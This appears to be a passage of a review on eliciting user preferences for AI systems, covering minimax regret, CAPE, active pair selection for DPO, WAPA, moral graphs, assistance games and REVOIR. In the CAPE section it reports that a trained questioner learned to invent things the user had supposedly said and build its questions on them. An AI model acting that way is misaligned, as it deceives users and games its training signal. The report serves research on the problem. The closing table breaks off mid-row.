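All of these methods need a prior. Chajewska and colleagues had 51 women's recorded utilities, but a new product or an unusual user may come with no such data. Minimax regret avoids the problem by working with ranges instead of probabilities. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit everything the user has said so far. The maximum regret of an option x is

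MR(x) = max over u in U, and over options y, of [ u(y) − u(x) ]

The maximum regret of an option x is the most the user could lose by getting x instead of their favourite option. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. For example, a travel assistant might know only a range for how much the user values each of four hotels, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Hotel | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Maximum regret |
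|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Garden | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Station | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Castle | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The Garden is the best choice because it could lose at most 4, which happens if it is worth 6 and the Station is worth 10. Every other choice could lose more.

Questions then narrow the ranges. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, compared several ways to choose them. One strategy is to halve the widest range. In the hotel example, this means asking whether the Castle is worth more than 4.5, and neither answer brings the smallest maximum regret below 4. Another strategy is to ask only about the current recommendation and the rival that could cause the most regret. Here this means asking whether the Station is worth more than 6, and either answer reduces the maximum regret to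 3. As with worked examples and tone, the widest range is not always the one that matters. Halving the widest range has a better theoretical guarantee, but focusing on the recommendation and its rival worked much better in their simulations, which included car rental and real estate.

A system that uses minimax regret doesn't need probabilities to make its final decision, but they can help it choose questions. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, tests three rules for choosing questions in simulated auctions. The most cautious rule assumes the user will give whichever answer helps least, and picks the question that reduces maximum regret the most in that case. It stalled after at most five questions in every run, because every question soon had a possible answer that would not immediately reduce maximum regret. At that point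 the system could guarantee only that the loss was below 0.8, on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rule weights the two possible answers by how likely they are. Within 20 questions, it brought the guaranteed limit on the loss below 0.1, and the actual loss was close to zero. This rule needs a rough prior, but uses it only to pick questions, so a bad prior may lead to more questions but doesn't invalidate the guarantee on the final choice.

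Critics call minimax regret too cautious because it guards against utility functions that hardly anyone has. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable priors over utility functions are hard to build, and that good average performance doesn't help a user who gets a bad result. They add that a few well-chosen questions often reduce the maximum regret so much that the cautious choice is close to optimal. They accept that a probabilistic method may be entirely appropriate where good data about similar people exist.

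### Robots that learn from comparisons

Robotics researchers adopted these rules because people find it hard to write a reward function for a robot, or even to demonstrate the behaviour they want. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short driving simulations and asked which they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars, and the system maintained a probability distribution over the weights. It generated each new pair so that the answer was expected to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it could.

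Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in that rule. When the model allows for noisy answers, a question comparing two identical movements gets the best possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. They replaced the rule with information gain, which scores such a pair zero for the same reason it rejects the confusing question to the tenant. It also favours pairs that a person can easily tell apart.

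Choosing questions by information gain about the weights can still waste questions on differences that don't affect behaviour. If a robot arm will never work near a window, the weight on avoiding glass doesn't change what it does, and many different sets of weights lead to the same movements. Evan Ellis, Bıyık and colleagues (2024) therefore aimed to learn only the differences in reward that affect behaviour, for instance by learning enough to rank the possible movements correctly. Their method did better than information gain about all the weights in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task. It brings information gain closer to value of information without requiring the designer to assign a value to every outcome.

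### CAPE: learning the pattern first, then asking

A language model has to account for many more possible preferences than a robot with a handful of features. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a two-stage method called CAPE, which relies on the fact that preferences tend to come in groups. Someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too, so one answer can provide information about several preferences.

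The offline stage uses complete preference profiles, which record how strongly each person in a population wants things like a conversational tone or formal definitions. CAPE considers 15 such criteria for each task. For each criterion, it fits a linear regression that predicts a person's rating from their ratings on the other 14. Each regression has 29 parameters, made up of a constant and two weights for each of the other criteria, one for whether the person has rated it and one for the rating itself. With about 400 criteria across all tasks, the total is roughly 12,000 parameters.

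The online stage starts when a new user arrives with no history. CAPE predicts the user's rating for every criterion, along with how uncertain each prediction is. It asks about one criterion, updates all its predictions and then chooses the next question. The information-gain version picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most across the criteria it has not yet asked about. After five questions, CAPE passes its predictions for every criterion to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

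In one example, two users asked why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asked both about a conversational tone. It then asked the user who strongly wanted that tone about humour, and the user who strongly rejected it about formal definitions. CAPE found all three of each user's preferences. A questioner trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions and found one preference for the first user and none for the second.

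Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems from PrefDisco, a benchmark for personalised reasoning. Each domain had 100 problems with 50 users per problem, and the test problems did not appear in training. A typical user cared about only two to four criteria. GPT-4.1 judged how well each answer fitted its user. A score of 0% means the answer was no better than a generic one, and 100% means it was as good as one written with the user's full profile.

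| Domain | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Mathematical | 74.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| Social | 82.1% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Commonsense | 72.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Mean | 75.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |

CAPE beat the reinforcement-learning system by 12 points, even though that system used a language model with 8 billion parameters to ask its questions. On the social and commonsense problems, CAPE scored higher after one question than the trained model did when it could ask 15. But the population average, a baseline that involves no questions and assumes everyone has typical preferences, also beat reinforcement learning in three of four domains. CAPE's five questions improved on that baseline by about five points.

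Most of those five points came from CAPE's inferences, and very little from its choice of questions. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations, results stayed near the population average however many questions the system asked. When they kept the correlations and picked questions at random, the score fell by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. Choosing adaptively saved about one question per user. On validation data, information gain was the best rule only for commonsense problems, while uncertainty sampling or a randomised version of it was best in the other three domains. When the system asks five questions about 15 correlated criteria, the answer to almost any question gives some information about the other criteria. Bose and colleagues expect the choice to matter more when the system can ask fewer questions or knows less about the population. It mattered a great deal in Wang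 and Boutilier's simulated flight bookings, where random questions did very badly.

The size comparison also needs care, because CAPE's 12,000 parameters choose questions from a ready-made list and predict ratings, while a large language model still writes the answer. CAPE's regressions also had a correct value for every criterion, whereas the trained questioner received only one score at the end of each conversation, so its training had to determine which questions had helped. With 20 criteria, there are more than a million possible sequences of five questions. Bose and colleagues suggest a more direct comparison that would give reinforcement learning the same belief model as CAPE and a reward after every question.

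They also trained a separate version of the questioner with a more cooperative simulated user, who added a sentence or two to each reply. This version learned to make up things the user had said. In a medical conversation, it opened with "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", based its other four questions on similar inventions, and found neither of the user's two actual preferences. The simulated user never objected, so nothing in training discouraged this.

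## Choosing comparisons and people when training one model for everyone

A developer with 3,000 pairs of answers and money for 50 labels faces much the same choice as the assistant with the tenant. Some questions will teach the model a lot and others almost nothing. On the view that elicitation is only about data efficiency, choosing which pairs to label is the whole problem.

### Early results with disagreement

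In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. They trained several reward models to predict which clip in a pair a person would prefer, then asked people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

Suppose three reward models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, while for another pair all three give 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the models disagree only about the first, and a label could help resolve that disagreement. For the second pair, the models may all be predicting that people choose at random, as they did with the confusing question to the tenant.

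The team then tested the system with parts removed and found that in some tasks choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance" compared with random choice. They called their rule a crude approximation and left the ideal criterion, the value of information, to later work. The research group Vitalab (2024) reports in a summary of the paper that agents did poorly when all their labels came from the start of training. As an agent improves, it soon behaves in ways that the early clips never showed.

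*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation, set out to explain these mixed results. It concluded that the benefit of active selection over random choice depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and the task.

### Picking pairs for a language model

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to DPO. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of a few thousand prompts, a selection rule picks 128 pairs for labelling, and training restarts from the original model with all the labels so far. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model, so each answer already has a score. The simplest rule that worked well picks the pairs with the largest gap between the two scores, which are the pairs on which the model is most certain.

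DPO corrects the model more strongly the more wrong it was. If the gap is 3, a label that contradicts the model gets a training weight of 0.95, and one that agrees gets 0.05. If there is no gap, either label gets 0.5. The rule is therefore useful while the model is often confidently wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such mistakes among the pairs the rule selected.

They tested the rule on two models with about 800 million parameters, one completing film reviews and the other summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 took the place of human annotators and also judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to a reference text. For reviews, the reference was the original model's output, and for posts it was a human-written summary.

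| Labels | Reviews, random pairs | Reviews, most certain pairs | Summaries, random pairs | Summaries, most certain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |

A combined rule, which first picks prompts where the model's answers are unpredictable, reached 89% on reviews with 512 labels. Random choice needed 768 labels to reach 88%, so the combined rule used about a third fewer labels. On summaries, choosing by certainty seemed to halve the labels needed, matching random choice with 256 instead of 512. But the standard errors are about one percentage point, as large as some of the differences involved.

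Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, look at how a label would affect the model's parameters. For each pair they compute a gradient g, which records how the difference between the two answers' rewards would change if each parameter moved slightly. The pair's score is

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V is built from the gradients of pairs that already have labels. V lowers the score of a pair that resembles earlier ones. If every labelled pair so far contrasted a long answer with a short one, another such pair would score low, and a pair that contrasted a friendly answer with a formal one would score high. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues use a small add-on set of parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

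They labelled 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs per round, using a reward model as the annotator. In tests on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, their rule led to higher average rewards than random choice for the same number of labels. The certainty rule did worse than random choice on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned something, a large gap usually means it is right, so it learns little from the label. They also found that the best training data depended on the model. Of three sets of comparisons, one was the best for one version of Gemma and the worst for another version that had been trained differently beforehand.

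Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose pairs by Fisher information, a classical measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features Φ, one comparison contributes

(Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ · p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The first part is larger when the two answers have very different features. The second is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a pair with a 99% favourite, so the evenly matched pair provides about 25 times as much information if the features differ equally. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Their method picks a batch that maximises the determinant of the summed information, which favours batches that cover many kinds of difference.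 In a comparison of eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, two classical design methods of this type performed best and most consistently.

This rule gives low scores to the lopsided pairs that the certainty rule selects, so researchers evidently disagree about what makes a comparison informative.

Zhao and Jun object that classical designs can use labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its range runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the same answer wins throughout. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the largest result, which here is the second pair.

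In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a clear winner and the other has a reward gap of only 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a design that keeps reducing the largest margin of error needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while the greedy rule needs about 200. On human choices from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other methods. It also did better at picking the best of eight answers, though some of those gains were within the margin of error.

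Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair, so a near-tie counts as much as a lopsided pair. But if annotators are nearly indifferent between two answers, users lose little when the model picks the wrong one. If the near-tie comes from two firmly opposed groups, more labels only show which group is slightly larger. So the value of information could be low in both cases. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

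### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined rule of Muldrew and colleagues on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept writing new answers during training, and judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5 labelled them. Choosing pairs with the rule did not consistently improve win rates over picking them at random, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

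Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs little guidance and that its newly generated answers are already varied enough to learn from, so sampling them at random provides diversity with almost no effort. For a similar reason, CAPE's random questions did nearly as well as the ones it selected.

Selection did help in one respect, by preserving general ability. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned harmlessness from the weakest judge, it lost an average of 12 points on standard ability tests with randomly chosen pairs, because some runs collapsed, but only 0.4 points with selected pairs. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. High win rates were also misleading under that judge, because some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting version but lost over 10 points on the ability tests.

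This result is evidence against one rule, tested on fairly small models. Lin and colleagues had already found the certainty part of that rule unreliable, and Oh and colleagues did not test gradients or Fisher information. The extra computing time matters less if the labels come from doctors or lawyers than if they come from another language model. But the reported savings may shrink with human annotators, whose labels are likely to be noisier. GPT-4 gave the same label on more than 90% of repeated comparisons in the tests by Muldrew and colleagues, while InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform alike when labels are very noisy.

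### What better selection leaves untouched

Even if a selection rule let a model learn as much from 100 labels as it had from 10,000 before, the assistant would still send the technical answer to everyone who asks about back pain. Annotators would still choose between two model-written answers on behalf of a user they had never met, and they could not ask for something neither answer offered.

Selection can also affect what the model learns, even with unlimited labels. A rule that changes the mix of comparisons might change which answer ranks first, as with the tenant's three emails.

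The data-efficiency view fits training one model for everyone fairly well, because the aim is to use less data to learn what annotators generally choose. It doesn't cover how to resolve uncertainty about the next user.

### Whose labels to buy

A developer can also save money by having a language model guess people's choices from their profiles and buying human labels only for some of them. The guesses will be better for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose guesses to replace. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a question of how to share a budget fairly. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), gives each person i a score Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A human label has no error. The method tries to maximise

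J = Σ wᵢ · (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight wᵢ lets the developer give some people priority. The parameter ρ controls how much more an improvement counts when it goes to someone whose preferences are poorly represented. At ρ = 1, it counts no more. At ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with a score of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.85.

The developer doesn't know how wrong a guess is before buying the label, so WAPA estimates the error from three other language models. Suppose the main model gives a person an 80% chance of preferring answer A, while the others give 30% on average. If 30% is correct, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8², or 0.46. If the others also gave 80%, it would be 0.16. WAPA buys the label with the largest estimated gain in J, updates that person's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove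 that this step-by-step procedure finds the best set of labels according to the estimates.

The method was tested on simulated people, with the correct labels hidden until it had chosen which to request. The table gives label quality for the African collection, on a scale where 100 means every label is correct. Each method except the first requested 20% of the labels. The priority group was a random tenth of the population.

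| Method | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random choice | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Main model's uncertainty | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing by the main model's uncertainty improved the average but helped the people whose preferences were worst represented no more than random choice did. WAPA did better on all three measures. Giving a group priority can harm others, though. With ρ = 1, doubling the priority group's weight gave that tenth of the population more than a third of the budget and lowered label quality for the rest. Setting ρ to −5 reduced this harm.

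Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting mixture of human and guessed labels. With 20% human labels and the settings in the table's last row, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% for choosing by uncertainty. The gains were modest in absolute terms, with WAPA leading the strongest rival, an earlier active-learning method, by at most about half a percentage point on average.

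The developer's choice of priorities also made little difference to the trained models. In the two collections where the team varied the settings, each measure changed by at most 0.13 points for people represented in training. A developer can use these weights to control who gets accurate labels, but accurate labels are weak evidence that the same people will get a noticeably better model.

The trained model takes a person's profile as input, so it can give different people different answers. Thirteen human raters ranked the answers by how well they suited the invented people. They placed WAPA's model about level with a model trained entirely on correct labels, although WAPA's came first less often. Nobody in the experiment judged answers to their own requests.

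### What people ask for in their own words

WAPA changes whose choices the developer records, but each record is still a choice between two answers. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people ask for when nobody gives them options. They analysed 1,500 responses from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Participants imagined instructing an AI model and described, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave.

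One researcher coded every response for the values it mentioned, using a list adapted from psychology, and a second independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness, at 23%.

People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced claims or expert consensus, some wanted to see all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts even if unpopular. Other requests conflicted directly. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on what the AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many responses came with conditions that a comparison between two answers doesn't record, such as that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise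 asked".

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such preferences. That is plausible, but they didn't train one to check. Two people who define truth differently may still prefer the same answer to most questions, and an annotator who picks the better-sourced answer gives the reward model some evidence about sources. The responses also show only what came to mind in a few minutes, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

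A small check of 50 PRISM conversations provides more direct evidence against relying on comparisons. The AI made factual claims in 12 of them, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. In two of the conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. People who want the truth can't reliably choose it if they don't know which answer is true, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't fix that.

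### Asking for reasons

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to collect the values behind people's judgements, and tested it with 500 Americans. A chatbot interviews participants, and the interviews produce "values cards", each describing something that a participant thinks should guide the model's response. Participants then compare these cards, and their comparisons form a moral graph. Each link in the graph connects one card to another that participants consider wiser in a particular context.

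Such a graph can give a different result from a vote. Suppose 60 people want the model to give a woman considering an abortion all the medical facts, and 40 want it to help her work out what matters most to her. A vote would favour the facts. But if half of the 60 read the other card and decide it is wiser, while hardly any of the 40 switch to the first, the graph favours the second value. People can recognise a good reason they hadn't thought of, and a count of first answers doesn't capture this. Each link also names a context, so a different value can win for a request about a school essay, for example.

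Klingefjord and colleagues give a further reason for consulting the public: as AI systems gain autonomy, models that only do what their operators tell them will also wage wars and create addictive products when told to, which could be catastrophic. This is an argument against letting the current user's wishes settle everything, however accurately a system elicits them. For example, the tenant's wishes can settle the tone of voice, but not whether to forge the landlord's signature, because forgery affects someone else.

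The method depends on people sometimes agreeing that another value is wiser than their own. The two sides in the PRISM responses disagree about limits on what an AI may say, and each might judge its own card wiser, so the graph would contain links in both directions. The trial also covered only three requests and one country, so its graph can't show what people elsewhere would consider wise. The model also often needs facts that a value doesn't supply. A card about preserving good relationships could guide the email about the boiler, but the model would still have to find out whether the tenant and the landlord get along.

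## When to ask and when to act

The assistant can ask whether the tenant and the landlord get along, or it can write a firm email and see whether the tenant objects. Ranking the possible questions doesn't settle this choice, because it doesn't compare the best question with doing the task without asking. That supports the critics who see elicitation as just one part of acting well under uncertainty.

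### What a question has to beat

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the tenant wants a firm email. A wrong email would cause the tenant 1 unit of trouble, and answering a question would cause 0.05. If the answer settles the matter, asking causes 0.05 units in total. Writing the firm email straight away has a 20% chance of being wrong, so it causes 0.2 units on average, and the assistant should ask. At 95% confidence both options cause 0.05 units, and above that the assistant should write the email without asking.

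Now suppose the tenant reads the draft first and can correct a wrong one with a short reply, so that a wrong draft causes a loss of 0.1 instead of 1. The expected loss from acting without asking is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. This is less than the loss from asking, even though the assistant is as uncertain as before.

| Confidence in the best guess | Act, no correction possible | Ask first | Act, then correct if wrong |
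|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A system that keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a threshold would treat equally uncertain cases alike, because it ignores how much harm a mistake would do.

The last column assumes that the tenant notices every wrong email. If tenants catch only half of them, acting first at 80% confidence has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.11, and asking is better again, at 0.05. Acting first is better only if tenants catch more than five in six wrong emails. They may not catch that many, since most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof found in ChatGPT conversations drew no complaint. But if tenants misread the question and give a misleading answer 15% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises to 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.2, which is no better than guessing.

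### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Work on AI alignment gave the critics' view a precise mathematical form. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a naive plan for alignment, which was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer from it a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI system to maximise that function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described two flaws in inferring rewards from behaviour this way. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if no robot were watching, so it doesn't account for teaching. Someone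 who wants help with the coffee tomorrow might slow down today, explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are.

Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a rule for how the state changes when the players act
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward R that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ
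- a prior over starting states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, chance picks a state and a goal. The human sees the goal and the robot does not. At every step t both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. They try to maximise

the expected value of Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, human's actionₜ, robot's actionₜ; θ)

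In the tenant's case, θ is the kind of email the tenant wants, and the assistant's actions are the messages it could send. A question is one of these messages. It produces no reward itself, and its benefit comes entirely from what the assistant can do after the tenant replies.

Asking and teaching can both be part of the best strategy, even though the rules don't mention either. Because the human and the robot share a reward, the robot has reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has reason to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human and a robot making office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

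Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better. A human working alone would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer that the human prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while a human who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

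Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same result on a larger scale in a simulation with 500 random goals for a robot navigating a grid. For each goal, they compared a demonstration that collected as much reward as possible with one chosen to be informative. The reward-maximizing demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The robot did better on every measure after the informative demonstrations. No people took part, so the experiment shows what a human should do in this model but not whether people do it.

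Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies in an assistance game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, a POMDP. This helps because problems with two decision-makers are extremely hard in general. The reduction introduces a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it gives the human a rule ("if you want a firm email, say this, and if you want a gentle one, say that") and tells the robot what to do. The only hidden parts of the problem are then the state of the world and the goal. It also follows that the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ to act as well as possible, not the details of the history.

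This coordinator is a mathematical device. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can program the tenant to follow a rule agreed in advance. In practice, researchers assume some model of how people behave and look for the assistant's best response to it. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the problem is again a POMDP, much like Boutilier's POMDP for preference elicitation. Unlike Boutilier's system, which asks questions and then makes a decision, an assistant in this game can work, watch and ask in any order.

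### What a robot loses by learning first

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah, Freire and colleagues, examines whether that freedom is worth having. It compares an assistance game with a system of two modules, where one works out what people want and the other then does it. Rohin Shah explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL, using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice.

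A robot is baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and would probably guess wrong. The crust is the same for all three, so the best plan is to make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. If the crust takes an hour, this saves Alice an hour compared with a robot that won't start until it knows what she wants. A system with separate modules for asking and acting can't represent this plan, because neither module can both ask questions and make crusts.

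The second benefit of planning questions and actions together is that the robot avoids questions that are irrelevant to what it will soon do. Shah imagines a household robot that first tries to learn everything its owner wants. It sensibly asks what time to serve dinner, but later it asks what colour the owner would paint the house and where the owner would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer would reveal something about the owner's preferences, so a module designed only to learn them would not rule these questions out. Recognising that the question about Mars can wait requires predicting what the robot will do in the near future, which is the other module's job. Asking the tenant about worked examples before writing to the landlord is the same mistake.

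A robot can also learn and help at the same time. When Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, a robot in an assistance game can fetch the mixing bowl at once. A two-module system would watch her make an entire pie before helping with the next one.

Alternating between the modules doesn't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues examined this common suggestion, in which the system might spend ten steps learning and then ten steps acting. The modules still don't share plans, so the learning module has no information about which preferences will soon matter, and the acting module can't leave a decision open until an answer arrives.

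The paper also shows that learning a reward first is equivalent to playing an assistance game in two phases, with communication only in the first. An assistant that may ask at any time can always choose to ask everything at the start. So the best policy for the full game is never worse than the best two-phase policy, and it is better whenever waiting makes a question less burdensome or shows that it is unnecessary. The critics are therefore right that an ideal assistant has no separate stage of elicitation.

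### Why nobody can compute the ideal assistant

The argument is about perfect agents, and Shah acknowledges that it doesn't cover how to build one. A perfect assistant would keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all each time she acted, which takes far too much computation for realistic goals.

The coordinator's problem is harder still, because its instructions to the human must cover every possible goal. With ten possible goals and five possible human actions, there are 5¹⁰ possible rules, or nearly ten million, for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a more efficient calculation that relies on the human's full knowledge of the situation. Even so, most games that researchers solved over the following years had about ten possible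 goals or fewer and took place on small grids.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same human and assistant play many times. The human knows something about the situation that the assistant doesn't, and the assistant observes only the human's actions. The paper's measure of success, "assistance regret", is the difference between the total utility the pair achieves and the total it could have achieved with the best joint policy, chosen in hindsight. This includes the losses the pair suffers while learning to work together, which a study of the finished strategy would miss. The work is most relevant to an assistant that serves one person on many similar tasks, and less relevant to one that helps a tenant once with a broken boiler.

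### REVOIR: comparing a question with an answer

A system can compare asking with acting without solving the problem perfectly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with REVOIR, a method that expresses an assistance game in ordinary language and needs no training. A language model writes the hypotheses, questions and answers, and a fixed procedure determines what to do with them.

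REVOIR first forms a belief about what the user wants. The language model reads the conversation, writes a few guesses (five in one experiment), and weights each by how well it fits what the user has said. Unlike CAPE, which chooses from a ready-made list of criteria, REVOIR can consider any intention that the model can put into words. But an intention missing from the model's guesses gets no weight.

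REVOIR then estimates the value of acting now. The model drafts one or more responses and rates how well each would serve each guessed intention. A response's expected reward is the weighted average of its ratings, minus any cost.

REVOIR estimates the value of a question by simulating what might follow. It samples one of the guessed intentions according to their weights, has the language model answer the question as a user with that intention would, updates the belief, and works out how good the best response would then be. It averages over the simulated answers and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and replying. In the experiment on ambiguous questions, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rose steadily to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 50 words, a 75-word reply from the user would add a penalty of 0.5, half the reward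 for a perfect answer.

The last ingredient is what happens if the user can object. REVOIR simulates a correction to its response in the same way as an answer to a question, and adds the reward it expects from trying again. The two values are then

V(act) = expected reward now + expected reward of a second attempt after a correction − cost of the correction

V(ask) = expected V(act) after the answer − cost of the question and the answer

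REVOIR asks when V(ask) is larger than V(act) and otherwise acts. When the user can't correct a response, the last two terms of V(act) disappear. With the tenant's figures, and a correct email worth 1, V(ask) is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. Without corrections, V(act) is 0.8, so REVOIR would ask. With corrections, V(act) is 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.98, so REVOIR would write the email.

### What REVOIR achieved

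Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each paired with several possible meanings. One language model played the user and another graded the answers. REVOIR answered correctly more often than ReAct, a standard way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Two variants of REVOIR were about as accurate as the original: one used information gain, and the other asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the variants asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

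Choosing questions by information gain therefore led to the right answers but wasted the user's time. How much this matters depends on how heavily each question is penalized. In a further test with a small Llama model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the penalty for each clarification, measured in correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. REVOIR did best once the penalty exceeded 0.008, or 0.002 if users could correct the answer. Other methods did better only when the penalty was close to zero.

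The same small model showed whether each method accounted for the value of a correction. Once users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while every other method needed more.

The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects. An agent has to carry out a task, such as making an omelette, for a user who has unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. All the main methods used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

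| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% | About five times as many as REVOIR with examples |
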